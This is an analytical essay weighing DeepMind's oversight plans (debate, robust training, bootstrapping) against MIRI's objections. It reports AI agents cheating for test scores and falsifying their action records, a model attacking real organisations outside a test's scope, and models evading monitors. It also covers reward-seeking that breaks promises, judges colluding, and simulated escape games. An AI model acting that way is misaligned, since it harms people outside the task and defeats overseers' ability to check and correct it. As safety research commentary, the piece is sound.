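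But the same events also support the reply about patching. The July repair closed particular holes but left the agents as inclined as before to look for others. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's later review identified underlying causes, such as rewards for cheating and tasks with no safe way to give up. It is harder to establish whether the new measures remove those causes. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks for outside researchers to examine that question after such incidents.

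The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, because they believed the scorer would read it. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. There was so much evidence that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Developers who plan to learn from failures need an accurate account of them, and this failure was already hard to reconstruct.

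The agents were trying to get a better test score and were careless about leaving traces. None of this shows an AI waiting until it can take over. The incident is good evidence that clumsy misaligned AI gives warnings, but it provides little evidence about AI skilled enough to wait. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

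### Models that suspect a test

A second incident that summer raised the separate problem of whether a model can recognise when a situation is real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

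The institute's researchers re-created the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

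Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that suspicion made the model behave better. It might also suspect a test in ordinary use and behave the same way there. But that would reassure developers only until a model had an opportunity that it knew no tester could fake, which is the condition Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

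UK AISI also found that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals. When testers told these models to escape from weak simulated environments, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The Hugging Face investigators relied largely on the agents' written reasoning to learn their motives. If later models write down less of their reasoning, developers will learn less from a similar failure.

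In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues, partly from its experience with earlier models, that its newer ones are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered. Two of the limitations it lists for this argument are close to MIRI's objection: models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

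METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's report, so it is better evidence about the strength of the company's case than about the models.

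Current models' limited capability is a sound reason to think they are still Before, but it cannot support any claim about After. Shah and colleagues expected safety cases based on limited capability to stop applying soon. Developers would then have to rely on safeguards and on evidence about models' goals, and METR had less confidence in these.

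## Whether AI systems can be used to oversee and align stronger ones

DeepMind plans to use AI to help people judge models that know more than they do. MIRI doubts that the AI helping them would be any more trustworthy than the AI being judged.

### Amplified oversight and debate

Shah and colleagues' target for amplified oversight is that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if they understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on how to judge it. The reasons matter, since a model might give an answer only because it will look right to the person checking it. Nobody could meet this target without help, so developers use AI to uncover the reasons.

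DeepMind puts most of its effort into debate. One of its examples is a legal contract several thousand pages long. As an illustration, suppose the client wants the right to leave an agreement on 30 days' notice. A model drafts a contract that seems to grant this, but a definition on page 2,140 makes the right worthless. A debate could run like this:

1. The model asserts that the contract does what the client asked.
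2. A second copy of the model, which earns reward by convincing the judge of a flaw, cites the definition and explains its effect.
3. The first copy answers that a later clause overrides the definition.
4. The second copy quotes that clause, which covers only unpaid bills.
5. A human judge reads the three short passages and decides for the second copy.
6. The first copy loses reward, and over many debates the model learns that hidden flaws are costly.

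The judge never has to read the whole contract. But the method works only if exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

Theorems about when this holds treat the judge as a computer that can do only a limited amount of work. Alone, such a judge can check answers that come with a short proof, a class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems with no known short proofs. It can do this because the debaters choose which part of the argument it sees. If every claim rests on ten others, there are 100,000 claims five levels down. The debaters pick one disputed claim at each level, so the judge follows a single path of five steps.

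The original proof assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. Later work removed that assumption, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power. Another refinement, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has no memory of the debate, which makes it harder for a liar to claim different things at different points.

Obfuscated arguments are a harder problem. Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the whole claim is wrong, but has only a 1% chance of showing the judge which part is false. In 2025 researchers analysed conditions under which some forms of debate still work despite such arguments, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The arguments that matter in practice may not meet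 those conditions.

A reader objected online that debate assumes that the debaters want the truth. One of the DeepMind paper's authors replied that it does not, because the game rewards honesty even in debaters who only want to win. But the author conceded that many of the theorems show only that honesty is one winning strategy, so a dishonest strategy might also win. Reinforcement learning may also fail to find the strategies the theorems describe. The judge does have to want the truth, and while this is reasonable to assume of a person, people dispute whether it can be assumed of an AI.

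### Robust training and bootstrapping

Debate takes too many resources to use on every action, so Shah and colleagues would use less resource-intensive AI judges for most cases and escalate the doubtful ones. These judges also make robust training practical, because AI can search for situations in which the model behaves badly and grade its behavior there. Debate is meant to stop developers from rewarding the wrong outputs, while robust training is meant for a model that has learned a goal that fits its training but makes it behave badly in other situations.

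A deceptive model could defeat this search by misbehaving only when it sees something its developers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Shah and colleagues suggest altering the model's internal activity so that it behaves as though it had seen the factors, then training against any misbehavior that results. They admit that this kind of search may fix only the failures that are easy to find.

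In bootstrapping, a model from the previous generation serves as the judge. This suits DeepMind's first line of defence, because if developers have succeeded in training aligned models so far, the older model will judge as well as it can.

Bootstrapping is less simple for the second line of defence, which must hold even if the models are misaligned. Measures that contain a misaligned AI programmer may not stop a misaligned AI judge from ignoring the programmer's misbehaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest using judges too weak to collude, or testing stronger judges with fabricated misbehaviour.

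### Checking plans that people do not understand

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot check the plans they would most need a superhuman AI to produce. Such a plan is valuable because it relies on things people do not know, and for the same reason they cannot foresee its effects. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why the air comes out cold. He concludes that if people can fully check an AI's plans in some field, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

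This is a strong objection to unaided review. It applies less to debate, because recognising a flaw can take less skill than finding it. An honest debater might teach the thirteenth-century judge the missing physics, one step at a time. But Shah and colleagues admit that some of a model's reasons may be impossible to put into words, because the model learned them as statistical patterns. Models are also solving more hard problems without visible reasoning, so there is less for anyone to inspect.

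Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to collude. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a machine, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks it. The designer commits to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. For this to work, the AIs must be able to reason about each other's code well enough to trust such a commitment, so his prediction is about superintelligence, not current models.

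DeepMind replies that a colluding judge has to keep quiet almost every time. If it had an independent 50% chance of letting each bad action through, it would still report at least one out of ten with a probability of 99.9%. Developers can then investigate or retrain the model. They can also test the judge on fabricated cases that closely resemble real ones, and paraphrase what the model writes to remove hidden signals. These are good precautions against moderately capable judges, but they fail if the two AIs agree to misbehave only in cases with some feature that the tests lack.

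Mowshowitz thinks debate falls far short of DeepMind's stated target. Two evenly matched models pointing out each other's flaws would not give a person all the reasons for an answer, and he doubts that people could understand those reasons anyway. He expects amplified oversight to fail at some point as AI improves, and says the disagreement is about how far it will get before then.

He proposes a test that researchers could run before superhuman AI exists. They would ask people who cannot code and are not especially clever to evaluate code, with AI help but no other outside resources. Other groups could judge graduate-level economics or poetry. To study a smaller skill gap, researchers could recruit people with somewhat more skill.

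Researchers had already run similar trials, with mixed results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it. A 2024 trial by Rein, in which language models debated about code in front of human judges with no coding experience, came closer to what Mowshowitz wants. Shah and colleagues describe its findings as mostly negative.

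Other debate trials give only modest support. Many used a reading test in which the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) raised the judge's accuracy by about 4% by training models to debate against themselves. On a broader set of tasks, DeepMind's own researchers found that debate did not significantly beat asking a weaker AI judge directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

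Debate might succeed in some of these cases with better debaters. But human judges will not improve in the same way, so it would be a bad sign for oversight of superintelligence if ordinary people could not follow even an honest and skilful debate about code. Success would be less informative, because no current model can mislead a judge as well as a superintelligence could.

### Whether good outputs produce good goals

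Yudkowsky would expect the model to learn the wrong goal even if the judges were always right. Training changes a model based on its behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. He thinks the first goals training finds will be ones that merely happened to earn reward, and that nobody has a general way to put a chosen goal into a model or check that it is there. The model can also earn reward by exploiting any systematic errors the judges make, and a powerful enough AI could earn it by deceiving or replacing the judges.

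DeepMind proposes to address the last two problems by improving the judges. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling people's biases and correcting for them. For goals that only seem right, they propose robust training, on the theory that a wrong goal will become apparent in some situation that developers can find. Recent evidence suggests that one kind of wrong goal might not become apparent in any such situation.

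In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether models pursue whatever they believe their grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

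| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 trials. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded completion. It became much more honest only when it believed that honesty would earn reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though the amount varied by evaluation. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run.

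In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86.

Robust training has difficulty separating a model that pursues reward from one that pursues what its developers want, because the two behave identically wherever the grader rewards the right thing. Adding training situations doesn't help if the reward-seeking model predicts the grader correctly in all of them, since it never loses reward for its motive. Better oversight would keep such a model well behaved while it was being overseen, but would do much less once the model could escape the grader or take control of it, which is the situation that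 concerns MIRI.

The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that a model's good outputs do not guarantee that it has the goal its developers intended. It doesn't show that o3 had long-term ambitions or wanted to take over, and the tested versions lacked the safety training that developers give a model before release. The method also cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or seeks it for some other purpose.

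But the same experiment is a partial answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can check for a goal. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose targets they already knew, then detected a motive that ordinary tests would miss. They taught the false beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a false claim in a prompt as a test, though a superintelligence might also realise that the training documents were false.

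### Asking AI to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to align a superintelligence would be too dangerous to trust. They write in their book that someone who wanted such help would "need an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses" (quoted in *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine*). But that person could trust such an AI only if they had already solved alignment. A human-level AI would be safer but, in their view, could not solve the problem.

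They had objected to this idea before. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, reported that they disagreed with an OpenAI plan that he summed up as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They still praised OpenAI for publishing the plan and challenged DeepMind to publish its own. When DeepMind did, its researchers presented automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work, not as their main aim. The objection therefore applies less to DeepMind's plan for Exceptional AGI than to what its researchers expect to do as superintelligence approaches.

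The critic who quotes the book's passage argues that AI agents people could trust with year-long research tasks would be enough, and that nobody needs an AI smarter than every genius. Thousands of these agents could align a slightly more capable successor, which would then align the next. No system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself, and the AI labour available for oversight would grow as the work got harder.

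A commenter answered that agents trustworthy enough for year-long tasks would be a large part of the solution, since current models still cheat on programming tasks that take an hour. Developers can often detect cheating in code automatically, but it's much harder to check whether a change to an AI has made it more trustworthy or only better at evading oversight. The commenter also expects new kinds of alignment problem at each level of capability. For example, stopping a model from making up facts may do little to help it stop its successor from flattering people.

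Small risks add up over a long chain, just as they do over a series of critical tries. But the total depends a great deal on whether the risk stays constant. As an illustration, suppose that the first model is aligned and that each of ten later generations has an independent risk of losing that alignment:

| Risk of losing alignment at each generation | Chance that all ten keep it |
|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% |
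| 5% at first, then half the previous risk each time | 90% |
| 5% at first, then one percentage point more each time | 37% |

The DeepMind author who defended debate online suggested that the risk might fall because a more powerful model can better find situations in which a model would misbehave, so developers can train its successor on a wider range of them. The author offered this as one consideration among several and thought that alignment could either improve or decline from one model to the next. This is a fair objection to assuming that the risk stays constant. But a better search for failures will not remove a motive that never produces a visible failure during training, and reward-seeking may be such a motive.

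In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how well such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds and a third model judged them. In another game, one model hid a malicious fault in a program and a second model looked for it. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

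The researchers rated the models' skill at each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and compared these with the models' general capability. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
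|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden fault in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, so the figure for debate, by far the best, is less impressive than it looks. More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges but not noticeably better at misleading judges. The results for hidden faults were less favourable, because greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

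Engels and colleagues also found that dividing the gap into smaller steps helps only in some games. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, and skill at both roles rises at the same rate as general capability. Under their formula, a single step across a 400-point gap then has a 50% chance of success. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. If neither side has an advantage at equal capability, splitting the gap in two lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

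These percentages are not forecasts for superintelligence, because the models were instructed to deceive, the games were simple, and the researchers extrapolated from single contests to whole chains without running the chains. Their calculation also assumes that once an overseer wins, the stronger model becomes trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. MIRI disputes this assumption, because a model can lose a game to its overseer, accept the correction and still have the wrong goals.
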